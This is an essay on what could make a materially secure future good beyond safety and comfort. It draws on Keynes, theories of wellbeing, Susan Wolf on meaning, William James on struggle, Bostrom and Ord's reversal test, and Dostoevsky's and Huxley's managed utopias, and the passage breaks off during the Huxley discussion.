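# What makes a future good beyond material security: meaning, struggle and optimised outcomes

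## What remains to be asked once people are safe and provided for

Most plans for improving the future aim at material security, meaning reliable freedom from poverty, avoidable illness and violence. A smaller body of thought, from philosophers, economists and novelists, starts from the assumption that everyone is already secure. These writers ask what else would make such a future good and whether people would lose anything of value in reaching it. They have argued mostly through imagined worlds, since no whole society has yet lived with such security.

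The economist John Maynard Keynes gave the question its best-known modern form. His essay began as a talk at a boys' school in Hampshire in 1928, and he spent two years revising it while the world economy slid into depression (The Japan Times, 2024). In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Keynes (1930) asked readers to look past the slump. He predicted that the standard of life in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years, which requires growth of only about 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year. He concluded that, barring major wars and a large rise in population, humanity would by then have solved its economic problem, the struggle for subsistence, or have the solution in sight. He answered the objection that human wants have no limit by distinguishing two kinds of need. The wish to outdo the neighbours may be insatiable, but needs that people feel whatever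 their neighbours have can be met.

Keynes proposed the essay's fifteen-hour working week partly as a treatment for idleness, though readers often take it as a forecast of how little labour a rich economy would require. He thought that for ages to come everybody would need to do some work to be contented, so people should share what was left as widely as possible, in three-hour shifts. He expected this only to postpone the difficulty. Economists in Pecchi and Piga's *Revisiting Keynes* credit him with foreseeing the rise in living standards, but working hours did not fall as far as he expected. According to Project Syndicate's *Labor’s Paradise Lost*, they stopped falling in the 1980s, and the well-off took most of the later gains in productivity.

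Keynes thought nature had shaped human impulses for the task of subsistence, which had occupied every earlier generation and every other species. Once people complete that task, he wrote, they lose their "traditional purpose". They then face what he called their permanent problem, how to use their freedom to live "wisely and agreeably and well". The word "permanent" is apt because the problem comes from economic growth, so getting richer would not solve it.

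Keynes's evidence was thin. He pointed to the wives of wealthy men, many of whom he thought were close to nervous breakdown because they had nothing to do, and to the idle rich, most of whom he thought had "failed disastrously" at leisure. But he described these people as having no duties or ties as well as no need to earn, and the lack of ties may have caused their trouble. Studies of people without work have since supplied better evidence. Keynes also expected later generations to handle leisure better, and he did not admire striving for its own sake. He wrote that the "purposive" man, always concerned with remote results, loves neither his cat nor its kittens but only the kittens' kittens. He hoped such people would give way to others who could enjoy things directly. Philosophers disagree about whether that would be a gain, because they disagree about what makes a life go well.

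### Three theories of wellbeing

A woman of fifty lives in the rich future that Keynes foresaw. She is healthy, has friends nearby and has more money than she can spend. She sleeps late, swims, watches films and enjoys nearly every day, but she doesn't work or try to achieve anything. Wellbeing is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, like most of the field, groups theories of wellbeing into three families, which lead to different judgements of how well her life is going.

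Hedonists hold that wellbeing consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. For the English utilitarian Jeremy Bentham, the value of a pleasure depended mainly on its duration and intensity. By that measure her life is excellent, and a career would improve it only if she enjoyed the career more than the swimming. Critics reply that, by the same measure, an oyster's life of faint pleasure would be better than eighty good human years if it lasted long enough. John Stuart Mill tried to avoid this conclusion by holding that some pleasures are of higher quality than others, so that reading Shakespeare outranks any amount of basic animal pleasure. A follower of Mill can therefore think her days rather poor. But then nobility, or something like it, seems to add value on its own account, which a strict hedonist cannot accept.

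On a preference theory, also called a desire theory, her life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. She lacks nothing if she wants her days as they are, but she does lack something if she has always wanted to write a novel and never starts, however pleasant her afternoons are. Wants can rest on ignorance, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a young man, brought up in a monastery, who chooses to remain a monk because he has no conception of life as a cook or a gardener. The idle woman may be in the same position, since someone who has never attempted anything hard does not know what she is turning down. Many theorists therefore count only the desires a person would have if fully informed. This can still give odd results. John Rawls, the American political philosopher, imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above everything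 to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns, and the informed version of the theory implies that this is her best life. Preference theories may also get the explanation backwards, since people usually want to write a novel because they think it worth doing, and it would be strange if wanting to write it were what made it worth doing.

Objective list theorists hold that some things benefit a person for reasons that do not reduce to pleasure or to getting what she wants. Their lists usually include knowledge and friendship, and often achievement. On this view, the idle life falls short because the woman has pleasure and friends but no achievements, though she might reject that reason herself. Critics find this élitist. Some theorists partly concede the point and adopt a hybrid view, on which the listed goods benefit people only when they also enjoy or want them. Forcing a career on her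 would then do her no good, but she would still be better off if she came to want one and succeeded in it.

Today the choice between these theories seldom changes what anyone should do for other people. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) observe that all three usually recommend providing more of the same things, such as money, education and health, because these are useful for nearly everything. They add that the theories agree only because of present conditions. A very advanced civilisation might create beings who live in bliss without knowledge or friendship, or who have every preference satisfied but little positive experience. Material security already goes some way towards making the theories' recommendations differ, because once everybody has these generally useful things, the remaining disagreements are about what is worth having for its own sake.

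### Happiness, meaning and purpose

People who feel uneasy about the idle woman often say that her life lacks meaning or purpose, and they may use the two words interchangeably. But meaning and purpose differ from each other and from happiness. Happiness, in the ordinary sense, is how a life feels from the inside. Purpose is a reason to act that comes from a goal one's own effort would help to reach. A meaningful life is one engaged with something worth caring about, an idea the philosopher Susan Wolf has developed.

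Wolf (2007), in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, starts from actions that neither self-interest nor duty explains well. A woman visits her irritable brother in hospital, sits up all night sewing her daughter's butterfly costume, or reworks an article long after the extra effort has stopped benefiting her. She acts out of love for her brother or daughter, or because she wants the argument to be sound. Wolf argues that lives acquire meaning when people love things worthy of love and actively engage with them, or in her words, "meaning arises when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness".

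Wolf argues that meaning requires both love and worth, using two cases in which one is missing. The first comes from the philosopher Richard Taylor, who reimagined the myth of Sisyphus, condemned by the gods to roll a stone uphill for ever. In Taylor's version, the gods take pity and put a substance in his veins that makes him love stone-rolling above everything. Taylor thought this turned a wretched existence into a very good one. Wolf disagrees, because although Sisyphus now feels fulfilled, his labour is as futile as before and something desirable is still missing. In her second case, the stone frightens off vultures that would otherwise attack a nearby town, but Sisyphus neither knows nor cares. His labour is now useful, yet it is hard to see how this gives his life meaning.

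Happiness is distinct from both purpose and meaning. A roller coaster gives pleasure but no fulfilment, while nursing a sick friend may be fulfilling but miserable. A man who digs a ditch only for the wage has a purpose, but perhaps little meaning. Meaning can also exist without a practical purpose. Wolf counts honouring a valuable thing as a way of engaging with it, alongside creating or protecting it, so somebody devoted to old music can honour it even though it is in no danger and needs nothing from her. This bears on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the post-instrumental condition, in which no practical end requires human effort. People in that condition could lose much of their purpose without losing as much meaning.

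Wolf argues that an interest in meaning can be important even if it surfaces only after basic needs are met. She grants that someone struggling to find food or shelter may have no time for it. If she is right, we should expect to hear about meaning most in a materially secure world.

Her account most needs a theory of what makes things worthy of love, but she doesn't offer one, and she calls the objectivity of value an unsolved problem in philosophy. Instead she offers conjectures drawn from activities that fail to give meaning. Stone-rolling and copying out *War and Peace* by hand seem useless and mechanical, so activities may be better sources of meaning the more useful they are, and the more they challenge people or develop their powers. An age of abundance would leave people fewer useful things to do, but not necessarily fewer challenging ones.

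### Taking one thing away

Writers have mostly used one method to find out whether struggle, freedom or surprise matters once people are secure. They describe a materially secure world, remove one feature, keep everything else the same, and ask whether anything of value has been lost. If so, they restore the feature's useful effects by some other means and ask again.

The second step is to separate instrumental value, which a thing has as a means to something else, from final value, which it has for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the difference with the question of why it is good to help people in need. The answer may be that it satisfies their needs, and if we then ask why that is good, the answer may be that it pleases them. The chain of answers has to stop at something whose goodness doesn't derive from anything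 else. If a world loses nothing when people get the effects of struggle by other means, struggle had only instrumental value.

The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore used an earlier form of this method against hedonism. He asked readers to consider a thing "in absolute isolation" and judge whether its existence would still be good. A hedonist must prefer a world containing only pleasure to one with very slightly less pleasure but also knowledge, love and beauty, which Moore thought absurd. Removing one thing from a full world is often the better test, because some things cannot exist in isolation. Being the first to climb a mountain, for example, depends partly on nobody having climbed it before. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, define intrinsic value as value that depends on a thing's internal properties and final value as value for its own sake. Korsgaard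 (2012), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, likewise warns against conflating the two. A first ascent could have final value even though much of what makes it special lies outside the climber.

The weak point of the method is the instruction to keep everything else the same, which readers may not be able to follow. Told of a secure and idle population, they picture boredom, loneliness and drink, and then judge the boredom. Stipulating that nobody is bored may only move the problem elsewhere, as in the case of Sisyphus. Wolf can think of only two ways a man could find stone-rolling fulfilling. Either the drug makes him see something in the stone that is not there, or it has dulled his mind until he cannot notice how futile the work is. She concludes that his fulfilment is itself defective. But Taylor could use the same observation to object to the experiment. If the only Sisyphus people can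 imagine is deluded or diminished, their distaste may be for delusion and diminishment, and we learn little from the case about futile work that a clear-headed man enjoys.

People enjoy reading or playing games more when they do not aim at pleasure, and probably more still if they believe these activities are valuable in themselves. So even if pleasure were the only thing of final value, people might well hold that belief and be influenced by it when they judge an imagined world. This gives hedonists a further reason to be cautious about such judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly warns against dismissing hedonism after a quick run through a single thought experiment. A verdict is more reliable when it holds across several cases that differ in what readers are likely to add to them.

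### Three roles for struggle

Struggle is sustained effort against an obstacle with a real chance of failure. An example is a climber who trains for three years, turns back from Everest twice in storms, and reaches the summit on her third attempt. Struggle need not involve suffering. It might cause good things, be part of some good things, or be good in itself, and people who defend it often move between these claims without noticing.

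A climber comes home fitter and braver, and with a close friend in the woman who shared her rope. Struggle produced these benefits, but they could have come about in other ways. Medicine might make her as fit, and friendships also begin in easier places. If struggle mattered only for these benefits, a rich society could give it up without loss, provided the substitutes worked.

Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, holds that achievement has no substitute. She compares a climber with someone who reaches the same summit by helicopter, and only the climber has achieved much. An achievement, for Bradford, is a difficult and competent process that ends in a product. The product may be worthless, since being on top of a mountain has no value in itself. The difficulty is relative to the person, so tying shoelaces can be an achievement for a man with one arm. Because difficulty is part of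 what an achievement is, no advance in technology could deliver the achievement without it. A hedonist can accept this account of what achievement consists of and still hold that a world without achievements would be no worse if people enjoyed themselves as much.

We can test whether struggle is good in itself by changing the story so that a third storm stops the climber a hundred metres below the top and she never goes back. She then has no achievement, because she didn't reach her goal. If her years of trying still had some value, leaving aside the fitness, the courage and the friend, it came from the struggle. Bradford is a perfectionist in the philosopher's sense, someone who thinks that exercising characteristically human capacities is good, and she counts the will among those capacities. On her theory, the climber's years of trying had value because difficult activity exercises the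 will extensively, which is good whatever else comes of it. The example needs care, though, because it is hard not to credit the climber with a lesser achievement, such as the height she did reach, and the new ending was meant to exclude achievement.

*Not Always Worth the Effort* (2019) argues that Bradford's account relies too heavily on the will. Measuring achievements by effort misjudges some central cases, so the paper proposes counting the full exercise of any of a range of human capacities instead. A master violinist who plays a very difficult piece with ease is a natural example. If this account is better, a secure world could contain a great deal of excellence with little effort.

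Washing clothes in a basin with a washboard is hard work, so Bradford's view seems to imply that everyone has a reason to do it. She accepts this but holds that stronger reasons outweigh it, since people have obligations to others and to their jobs, and more valuable achievements to pursue. She adds that the idea is less strange than it looks, given how many people bake bread or brew beer at home when they could easily get better elsewhere. However, her appeal to jobs and obligations would mostly fail in a materially secure world, where people would have few of either that were pressing. The case against washing by hand would then depend mainly on whether people had more valuable achievements to pursue.

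## A town without trouble: William James on struggle

### A week at Chautauqua

In the 1890s, the American psychologist and philosopher William James spent a week at the Chautauqua assembly, a gathering for adult education beside a lake in upstate New York. It gave him a small, real example of a secure world, which philosophers usually have to invent when they ask what such a world would lack. James described his visit in a lecture to students, "What Makes a Life Significant", which is available in full in Project Gutenberg's *Talks To Teachers On Psychology*.

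James found a town of many thousands of people in a forest, with good drains, a college, model schools, a choir of seven hundred and clubhouses for the various churches. Anyone could sail, swim, cycle or hear a popular lecture every day. The town had no poverty, drunkenness or crime, and no police. He had come for a day out of curiosity and stayed for a week because the ease of the place charmed him.

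Then he left, and was surprised to feel relief. He caught himself wanting "something primordial and savage", even something as bad as an Armenian massacre, to set the balance straight. The town now seemed too tame, its culture second-rate and its goodness uninspiring. This puzzled him, because Chautauqua had achieved on a small scale the security, intelligence, humanity and order that civilisation had been striving for.

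James decided that the town lacked "precipitousness", meaning strenuousness, intensity and danger. Good had won there so completely that no trace of the fight remained. He thought that human emotions seem to require "the sight of the struggle going on", and that things become ignoble once people are only eating the fruits of victory. He began to fear that the whole world was turning into an enormous Chautauqua, and that anyone who wanted intensity would soon have to look for it in novels and poems.

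James was describing what an onlooker needs to see, which is a poor argument for preserving real hardship. People who need only the sight of a contest can watch one at a theatre or a ball-field, and Chautauqua had a ball-field. His complaint counts against a secure society only if struggle does something for the people who struggle, or makes their lives better.

### From the ironworker to Tolstoy

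As his train neared Buffalo, James saw a workman high up on the edge of an iron structure. He realised that he had been looking at life as a remote spectator and had missed the heroism around him because he expected it to look as it does in romances. Miners, sailors, firemen and railwaymen needed courage every day. He remembered old peasant women he had seen in Vienna, whose labour in the fields supported all the city's splendour. He now thought Boston should put up monuments to the Italian and Hungarian labourers in its subway rather than to generals and poets.

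An excerpt of James in the American magazine *The Sun* stops at about this point and leaves out the massacre. Anyone who knows only a version like this will think that he ended by praising manual labour, but most of his argument comes later.

James noticed that he had come to share the view of Leo Tolstoy, the Russian novelist. In *My Confession*, Tolstoy wrote that the labouring poor met illness and misfortune calmly and often died with joy, while people of his own class complained about their fate. Tolstoy came to regard the arts and sciences as charming pastimes and the life of working people as the real thing. On this view, the worth of a life depends on the courage, patience and kindness with which a person meets difficulties. Everybody has difficulties, so rank and education hardly count. James says this view satisfied him for a time.

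James later concluded that Tolstoy had overcorrected. He now granted that the people at Chautauqua must have had some inner stress, even if a visitor could see little of it. He also suspected that the same amount of courage is worth more in someone carrying out a far-reaching task than in someone chopping wood just to stay alive.

James's main evidence came from Walter Wyckoff, who had worked as an unskilled labourer, pulling down buildings at West Point. The men in Wyckoff's gang sold their strength because they would otherwise go hungry. Their boss drove them as hard as he could, while they did as little as possible. Wyckoff found no pride in the work and no sense of achievement, only monotony and the wait for the signal to stop. James called lives like these men's "hard, barren, hopeless lives".

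James agreed that the labourers' lives were barren and asked why. Dirt could not be the reason, since the explorer Fridtjof Nansen got much dirtier on his polar expedition and nobody thinks the worse of his life. Callousness could not be the reason either, since soldiers have to become more callous than labourers and people still honour them. James also ruled out poverty and the lack of finer pleasures, because many heroes have been poor and missionaries have given up those pleasures. He concluded that none of these conditions, separately or together, explained why the labourers' lives were barren.

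### An ideal joined to effort

James's own explanation was that most of the gang worked for no ideal. They put up with the backache for tobacco, beer, a meal and a bed, then began again the next day. Wyckoff did the same work beside them, but he had dared himself to see it through and, above all, he wanted to understand other people's lives. James thought this gave Wyckoff's work a heroic significance that theirs lacked.

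James defined an ideal as something that a person consciously has in mind, that brightens their outlook, and that is new to them. Routine doesn't qualify, though one person's routine can be another's ideal. His audience, for example, never had to think about staying out of the gutter, but for somebody close to it that aim might be worth every effort.

Ideals are not enough by themselves either. James called them "the cheapest things in life", since sentimentalists and drunkards may have plenty of them. If ideals were enough, he argued, college professors would lead the most significant lives, a conclusion he expected his audience to find absurd. He thought that if a man never risks or endures anything for his ideals, people respect him less the more fine ideals he has. For James, a significant life therefore needs "some unhabitual ideal" together with fidelity, courage and endurance. If he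 had to choose between ideals and endurance, he would side with Tolstoy and choose endurance.

Imagine two people who live all year in a town like Chautauqua. One has meant for twenty years to write a history of the lake but has never opened a notebook. He has an ideal, but on James's view it adds little significance to his life. His neighbour swims across the lake every morning, even in November, purely out of habit. She has endurance without an ideal, and James would think slightly better of her than of him. If the man then starts his history and spends six years in archives, unsure whether he can write or whether the story is worth telling, he has both an ideal and endurance, although he has faced neither poverty nor danger.

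James's conclusion therefore does not rule out a significant life in the sort of town that had repelled him, and he more or less accepted this. He closes the lecture by claiming that wherever there is life, people will have the chance to combine an ideal with effort. He expected wealth to become more evenly distributed, but did not think this would make any vital difference on a large scale to the lives of later generations. He also thought it presumptuous to claim that one age contained more significance than another.

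James still had some doubts about comfort, however. Near the end he quotes Fitzjames Stephen, an English barrister, who imagined passengers crossing the Atlantic in a ship so large that they never felt the waves. Stephen wrote that they would have a pleasant voyage but would hardly know the ocean as well as people who had struggled across it in small boats. James does not explain how this fits with his view that every age offers the same chance of a significant life. Perhaps security deprives people of some knowledge of the world but still leaves them able to live such a life.

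James gives no test for which ideals are worth having. Wolf holds that meaning requires loving something worthy of love, but James says that ideals are relative to the lives of those who hold them. A gang that spends three years tunnelling into a bank vault, for example, has an unusual aim and plenty of courage and endurance. James says it takes intelligence to tell which new aims are truly ideal, but he doesn't explain how.

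He also measures significance by what outsiders admire. If somebody enjoys ideals without effort, James dismisses the joy as that person's "own private sentimental matter". But a life can earn admiration without going well for the person who lives it. A hedonist would think life is going well for the man with the unwritten history, as long as he enjoys his afternoons.

### A substitute for war

James's best-known essay, *The Moral Equivalent of War* (1910), treats struggle as a cause of good character as well as a part of a significant life. He gave a first version as a speech at Stanford University in 1906. James was a pacifist who thought other pacifists misunderstood their opponents. He observed that hardly any Americans would replace the Civil War in their history with a peaceful settlement, yet none would start another such war for similar benefits.

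Pacifists kept listing the costs and horrors of war, but militarists already admitted those. Militarists feared a world in which people no longer needed hardihood and would grow soft. James partly shared this fear. He called the martial virtues, including courage, contempt for softness and the surrender of private interest, "absolute and permanent human goods". He did not believe a lasting peace could be a mere "pleasure-economy".

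He therefore looked for a substitute for war that would produce the same virtues. In 1902 he had suggested voluntary poverty, according to his biographer Robert Richardson, quoted in Waging Nonviolence's *William James’ wars against war* (2010). He now proposed conscripting all young people for some years into an "army enlisted against Nature". Rich young men would mine coal, load freight trains, fish in December, wash dishes and clothes, and build roads and skyscrapers, with some choice of job. James expected them to come home with "healthier sympathies and soberer ideas".

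James intended the draft partly to make life fairer by sharing toil more evenly, since accidents of birth left some people with nothing but toil and others with nothing but ease. He thought people would do even painful work cheerfully if they knew it would not last for the rest of their lives. He cited priests and doctors as examples of people who acquire martial virtues without war, but he had no evidence that a few years in a mine would instil those virtues in rich young people who did not want to be there.

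In September 1910 The Spectator's *the military spirit and pragmatism* observed that rich young men already sought out dirt and disease by travelling rough. Under James's scheme they would drive a dust-cart instead, which was no more disgusting and more immediately useful. The usefulness matters because James thought people gain dignity from knowing that their community needs their service. In 1910 somebody had to dig the coal, but where machines dig it, a conscript with a pick would know that nobody needed him. James's scheme keeps struggle without war, but it depends on there being necessary work.

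Mines and winter fishing boats were also dangerous, so conscripts doing real work there would have to give up some material security. James accepted this and called their service a "blood-tax". *A Call to Arms?*, an academic article on the essay, finds a more basic difficulty in James's unargued assumption that the health of the state is a good people ought to seek.

### The evidence of people who can leave

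James's relief on leaving Chautauqua is weak evidence about the people who stayed. He was there for a week, and many of the others were presumably on holiday too. Someone resting after a year of teaching is not living without struggle. James's companion lecture, *On a Certain Blindness in Human Beings*, supports this objection. It argues that people feel the importance of their own duties but not of other people's, which makes outsiders bad judges of what a life is worth. James recognised that he had made this mistake about the ironworkers and miners. He may have made it again about Wyckoff's gang. He suggests that some of them might be working for their families, their religion or their class, but soon afterwards says that most labourers have no ideals.

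A defender of James might answer that the residents' contentment wouldn't settle the question either, as Taylor's happy Sisyphus shows. This is fair, but it doesn't support James. A better answer is that his conclusion doesn't depend on his relief. He reached it by comparing people who have ideals, or effort, or both, and these comparisons would hold even if he had enjoyed his whole stay at the lake.

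The comparison between Wyckoff and his workmates is flawed, however, because he had chosen his job and could leave it, while they would have gone hungry if they had left. His freedom, and not just his ideal, may explain much of why his labour seems nobler. People who praise hardship are often in Wyckoff's position. James described himself as a professor "drawing a full salary", and no Armenian would have wished for a massacre to relieve boredom. Phillips Brooks, a preacher whom James quotes in praise of poverty, admitted that such praise can sound like mockery.

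James did not want anyone to stay in such a life for good. His draft would make the rich do their share and would release everybody after a few years. His defenders can add that if hardship is better when people can leave it, a secure society is a good place for it, because anyone there could attempt something hard, fail, and still eat. Endurance does count for less when a person can stop at any moment, but secure people can still take on things that are hard to drop halfway, such as bringing up a child or sailing alone across an ocean.

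### Would more struggle be better?

James may also have preferred the outside world because he was used to it. Psychologists and economists have found that people tend to prefer whatever they already have. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, describe a study of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of reliability and price. Most customers chose to keep the service they had, including 60.2 per cent of those with the reliable supply and 58.3 per cent of those with the unreliable one. Only 5.7 per cent of the first group chose the second group's cheaper, less reliable service, and only 5.8 per cent of the second group chose the reliable one.

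Bostrom and Ord call a preference of this kind status quo bias when it is a mistake, and they propose a test for it. The test is to ask people who think that raising some quantity would make things worse whether lowering it would make things better. If they think that would be worse too, they are claiming that the present amount is better than anything close to it. Most quantities could take many values, and only a few of those are better than the values near them, so it would be a coincidence if the present value were one of the few. People who believe that it is should be able to explain why, and if they can't, they have reason to suspect they are biased. Bostrom and Ord devised the test for human intelligence, which many people would not want to raise or lower.

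The same test works for struggle. Someone who shares James's first reaction thinks that less struggle would be worse. More struggle would be easy to arrange. A city could shut off its piped water, so that everybody had to fetch their own from a river. Universities could burn their textbooks, so that each generation had to work out calculus again and might fail. Hardly anyone wants either. If both less and more struggle would be worse, the present amount must be about right, and it is hard to see why, especially as that amount keeps changing. A Bostonian of 1899 and a Bostonian today cannot both be correct that their own age has the right amount, unless the best amount has changed in step with the actual one.

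A defender of James might say, as Keynes believed, that evolution fitted human beings for struggle. But this would favour the amount of struggle that prehistoric hunters faced, not the present amount. Bostrom and Ord add that evolution selects for leaving descendants, not for living well. Janhonen replies in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern* that innate inclinations, such as the pull of the familiar, probably have some lasting adaptive value. That seems a reason to make changes carefully, but a weak reason to refuse them.

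Another possible answer is that people brought up to work would suffer if the need for work suddenly vanished. Bostrom and Ord's second version of their test accounts for such costs. We could apply it to struggle by supposing that a blight makes farming harder, and farmers adopt new machines that make it easier by exactly as much. Years later the blight dies out, and farming becomes easier than ever. If nobody would smash the machines or bring back the blight to restore the old level of toil, then less toil looks like an improvement, even allowing for the disruption.

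Most people would probably accept this about farming but not about mountain climbing. Suppose loose rock makes a climb harder, better equipment makes up for it, and the rock later settles. Many climbers would then leave the new equipment at home, because they climb partly for the difficulty, whereas farmers mostly want the crop.

The test has critics. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that Bostrom and Ord overlooked a way people can justify preferring the present, and that the test is useful in fewer cases than they supposed. Hofmann (2020), in *Progress bias versus status quo bias in the ethics of emerging science*, contrasts status quo bias with an opposite bias towards progress. Enthusiasts for a secure future could have this opposite bias.

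Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, argues that favouring the status quo is sometimes fully rational, because people can have good reason to keep valuable things that already exist. This would explain why James's Americans would neither erase the Civil War nor fight another. It might also justify a fishing town keeping its boats after it no longer needed them. But because the argument concerns things that already exist, it does not support creating new hardships for people who would otherwise grow up secure.

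James has a simpler answer, because he never thought the present amount of struggle was best. He wanted less toil for labourers who had nothing else and more for rich young men who had none. Bostrom and Ord accept that someone who would move a quantity in the opposite direction to the proposed change may pass their test. Their example is the philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposes the genetic enhancement of children and seems to think that parents already have too much influence over them. James could add that struggle is not a single quantity, since toil without an ideal could disappear while people put more effort into their ideals.

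James's defenders can also point out that removing almost all struggle would be a very large change. Bostrom and Ord concede that their test is less conclusive about such changes, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain a best point. People can consistently believe that no struggle at all would be too little and that the gang at West Point had too much, without knowing what the best amount is. But they should then be willing to consider that much less struggle than they are used to might be an improvement.

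## Societies managed for happiness: Dostoevsky, Huxley and Orwell

James could leave Chautauqua by train when he tired of it. The novelists Fyodor Dostoevsky and Aldous Huxley wrote about societies that would be harder to leave, because their planners work out what makes people happy and arrange everything to provide it. In each writer's work, a character who would rather be miserable argues against such a society.

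### The Crystal Palace

Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground* (1864) opens with a bitter former clerk's long tirade against the Russian radicals of his day. Young (2012) reads the book primarily as a response to one of them, Nikolai Chernyshevsky. Chernyshevsky, a rational egoist, held that people pursue their own advantage and would behave well if they understood what it was. The heroine of his novel *What Is to Be Done?* dreams of a future built in the style of the Crystal Palace, the glass and iron hall of London's Great Exhibition of 1851.

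The clerk imagines this dream coming true. Scientists discover the laws of human action, work out in advance what everyone will do, and enter it all in an index like a table of logarithms. Every question has an answer, and life holds no more incidents or adventures. Then, he predicts, some gentleman with an ironical face will stand up amid the general prosperity and propose kicking the whole thing over, so that people can live by their own foolish will again. The gentleman will find followers. Set out as an argument, the clerk's case runs roughly as follows:

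1. Planners who list what is good for people include prosperity, wealth, freedom and peace, but leave out choosing for oneself, however foolishly.
2. People care about this more than about everything on the list, and will harm themselves to keep it.
3. Nobody can choose for themselves once a table settles what each person will do.
4. So people in the palace would wreck it, and would have a good reason to.

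The clerk expects his opponents to reply that independent choice is just one more advantage that planners can add to their list. He answers that it fits no classification and shatters every system. That is true of a plan that fixes what each person does at every hour, because it leaves no room for choice. But planners could provide food, houses and doctors and otherwise leave people to live as they liked.

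The clerk's evidence about what people care for is weak. He describes a friend who lectures everyone on their true interests and, fifteen minutes later, acts against his own. He adds that one can call world history anything except rational. But people who act against their interests are often tired, angry or mistaken, and few do it to prove a point. The clerk is also an unreliable witness, since he later claims not to believe a word he has written, then says he does believe it but suspects himself of lying.

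The claim that a table predicting our choices would take away our free will confuses prediction with control. A woman may know that her husband will order the soup, but he still chooses it. Dostoevsky's clerk objects that twice two makes four without his will, so a will that always agrees with the arithmetic is no will. But the wife's prediction is true partly because her husband likes soup, whereas the sum doesn't depend on what he wants.

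It does matter whether people can read the predictions. If a man can read an index of his own future actions and is determined to contradict it, the index will be wrong. The clerk supposes that scientists might calculate even this rebellion, and says that a man would then go mad on purpose to win his point. It is hard to see what he would win, since someone who always does the opposite of what the index predicts depends on it as much as someone who obeys it.

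The clerk has another objection that is closer to James's. He suspects that people love building the palace but do not want to live in it, as a chess player loves the game more than its end. Unlike ants, who are content with a finished ant-heap, people feel awkward, he says, once they have reached a goal. This would be a reason to leave the inhabitants something to build, whether or not anyone can predict what they will do.

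The Underground Man would accept the palace under some conditions. He says he would shelter from the rain in a hen-house but would not call it a mansion out of gratitude. If his opponents want him to accept less than a mansion, they will have to change what he desires, as Huxley's planners do to their citizens, and he invites them to try.

### What the Controller gave up

Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) describes a World State that grows its citizens in bottles and conditions them from infancy to want what they will get. When anything still upsets them, they take a drug called soma. In *Aldous Huxley and the Rebels against Happiness*, Farrell (2023) notes that some details closely resemble Yevgeny Zamyatin's novel *We*, which Huxley denied having read, and that much of what the two books share comes from H. G. Wells.

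Late in the novel, Mustapha Mond, the Controller for Western Europe, debates with John, a young man from an Indian reservation whom everyone calls the Savage. John knows Shakespeare's plays and cannot understand why the State bans them. Mond agrees that *Othello* is better than the "feelies", films whose audiences feel what the actors feel. But he says that nobody can write tragedies without social instability, and that people with no husbands, wives or fear of death could not understand them. The State also restricts science, permitting research only on immediate practical problems, since any real discovery might upset the social order. Mond was a good physicist until his superiors made him choose between exile on an island, where he could have continued his research, and a career in government.

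The World State gave up religion for a different reason. Mond reads out passages from two religious writers who thought that people turn to God as their youth and prosperity fail. In the World State neither fails before death, so people have no losses for religion to compensate. Mond sees no need for heroism either, because it depends on wars, temptations or divided loyalties, and he calls nobility and heroism "symptoms of political inefficiency".

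Mond argues that universal happiness requires a stable society, that serious art, free science and religion either need instability or cause it, and that happiness matters more than they do. The third premise is a value judgement, but he supports the first two with experiments. When the Controllers settled Cyprus with twenty-two thousand Alphas, the cleverest caste, the colony had a civil war within six years. When they cut the working day in Ireland to four hours, the Irish became restless and took more soma. But Huxley invented both results, so readers can learn from them what he feared or found funny and nothing about how real people would behave.

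Mond supports the premise about value by appealing to the Nine Years' War. He says that when anthrax bombs were falling, people stopped caring about truth and beauty and would have accepted almost any control for a quiet life. Frightened people may well make that bargain, but it does not follow that their descendants, who have been safe for centuries, should keep to it.

The Savage argues that courage, nobility and tragedy are worth more than comfort, and that they are possible only where people can suffer real losses. When he suggests that there is something in living dangerously, Mond agrees. Mond's society has removed danger but reproduces its useful effects with the Violent Passion Surrogate, a compulsory monthly treatment that floods the body with adrenalin and gives all the tonic effects of fear and rage. The Savage replies that he likes the inconveniences of danger, so he must value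 it for more than its effects on his health.

Mond then tells the Savage that he is claiming the right to be unhappy, and the Savage agrees. Mond adds the rights to grow old and ugly, to have cancer and syphilis, to starve, to catch typhoid and to suffer torture. After a long silence, the Savage claims them all.

The Savage should have refused Mond's list of miseries, though the exchange is effective on the page. He wanted poetry, danger, freedom and goodness, and Mond has given him no reason to believe that these come only with typhoid. Many people protected from disease have written good poems. Claiming a right to be unhappy is also different from thinking unhappiness is good. A patient can insist on her right to refuse an operation without believing that her illness improves her life.

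In his 1946 foreword to *Brave New World*, Huxley wrote that the story's most serious defect was that the Savage can choose only between an insane life in Utopia and a primitive one in an Indian village. If he rewrote the book, he said, he would add a third option, a community of exiles who cooperate freely and make science and technology serve them. He also admitted that he had let the Savage talk more rationally than his upbringing would justify, for dramatic effect.

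### With the doors open

Readers may object that the rulers of these societies use force, that they decide what people will want, that great goods have disappeared, or that everything is predictable. If the World State unlocked its library, opened its borders and kept only those who agreed to stay, the objections that depend on its inhabitants being captives would no longer apply.

The objection to force would then no longer apply. It is serious in the novel, where Mond bans books and three footmen carry off the weeping Bernard Marx when he learns he is being sent to an island. But exile already comes close to being a way out of that society. Mond says the most interesting people anywhere live on the islands, and the writer Helmholtz Watson happily picks the Falklands because he expects to write better in a bad climate. The islands would be unobjectionable if anyone could go and the Controllers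 could not force anyone to.

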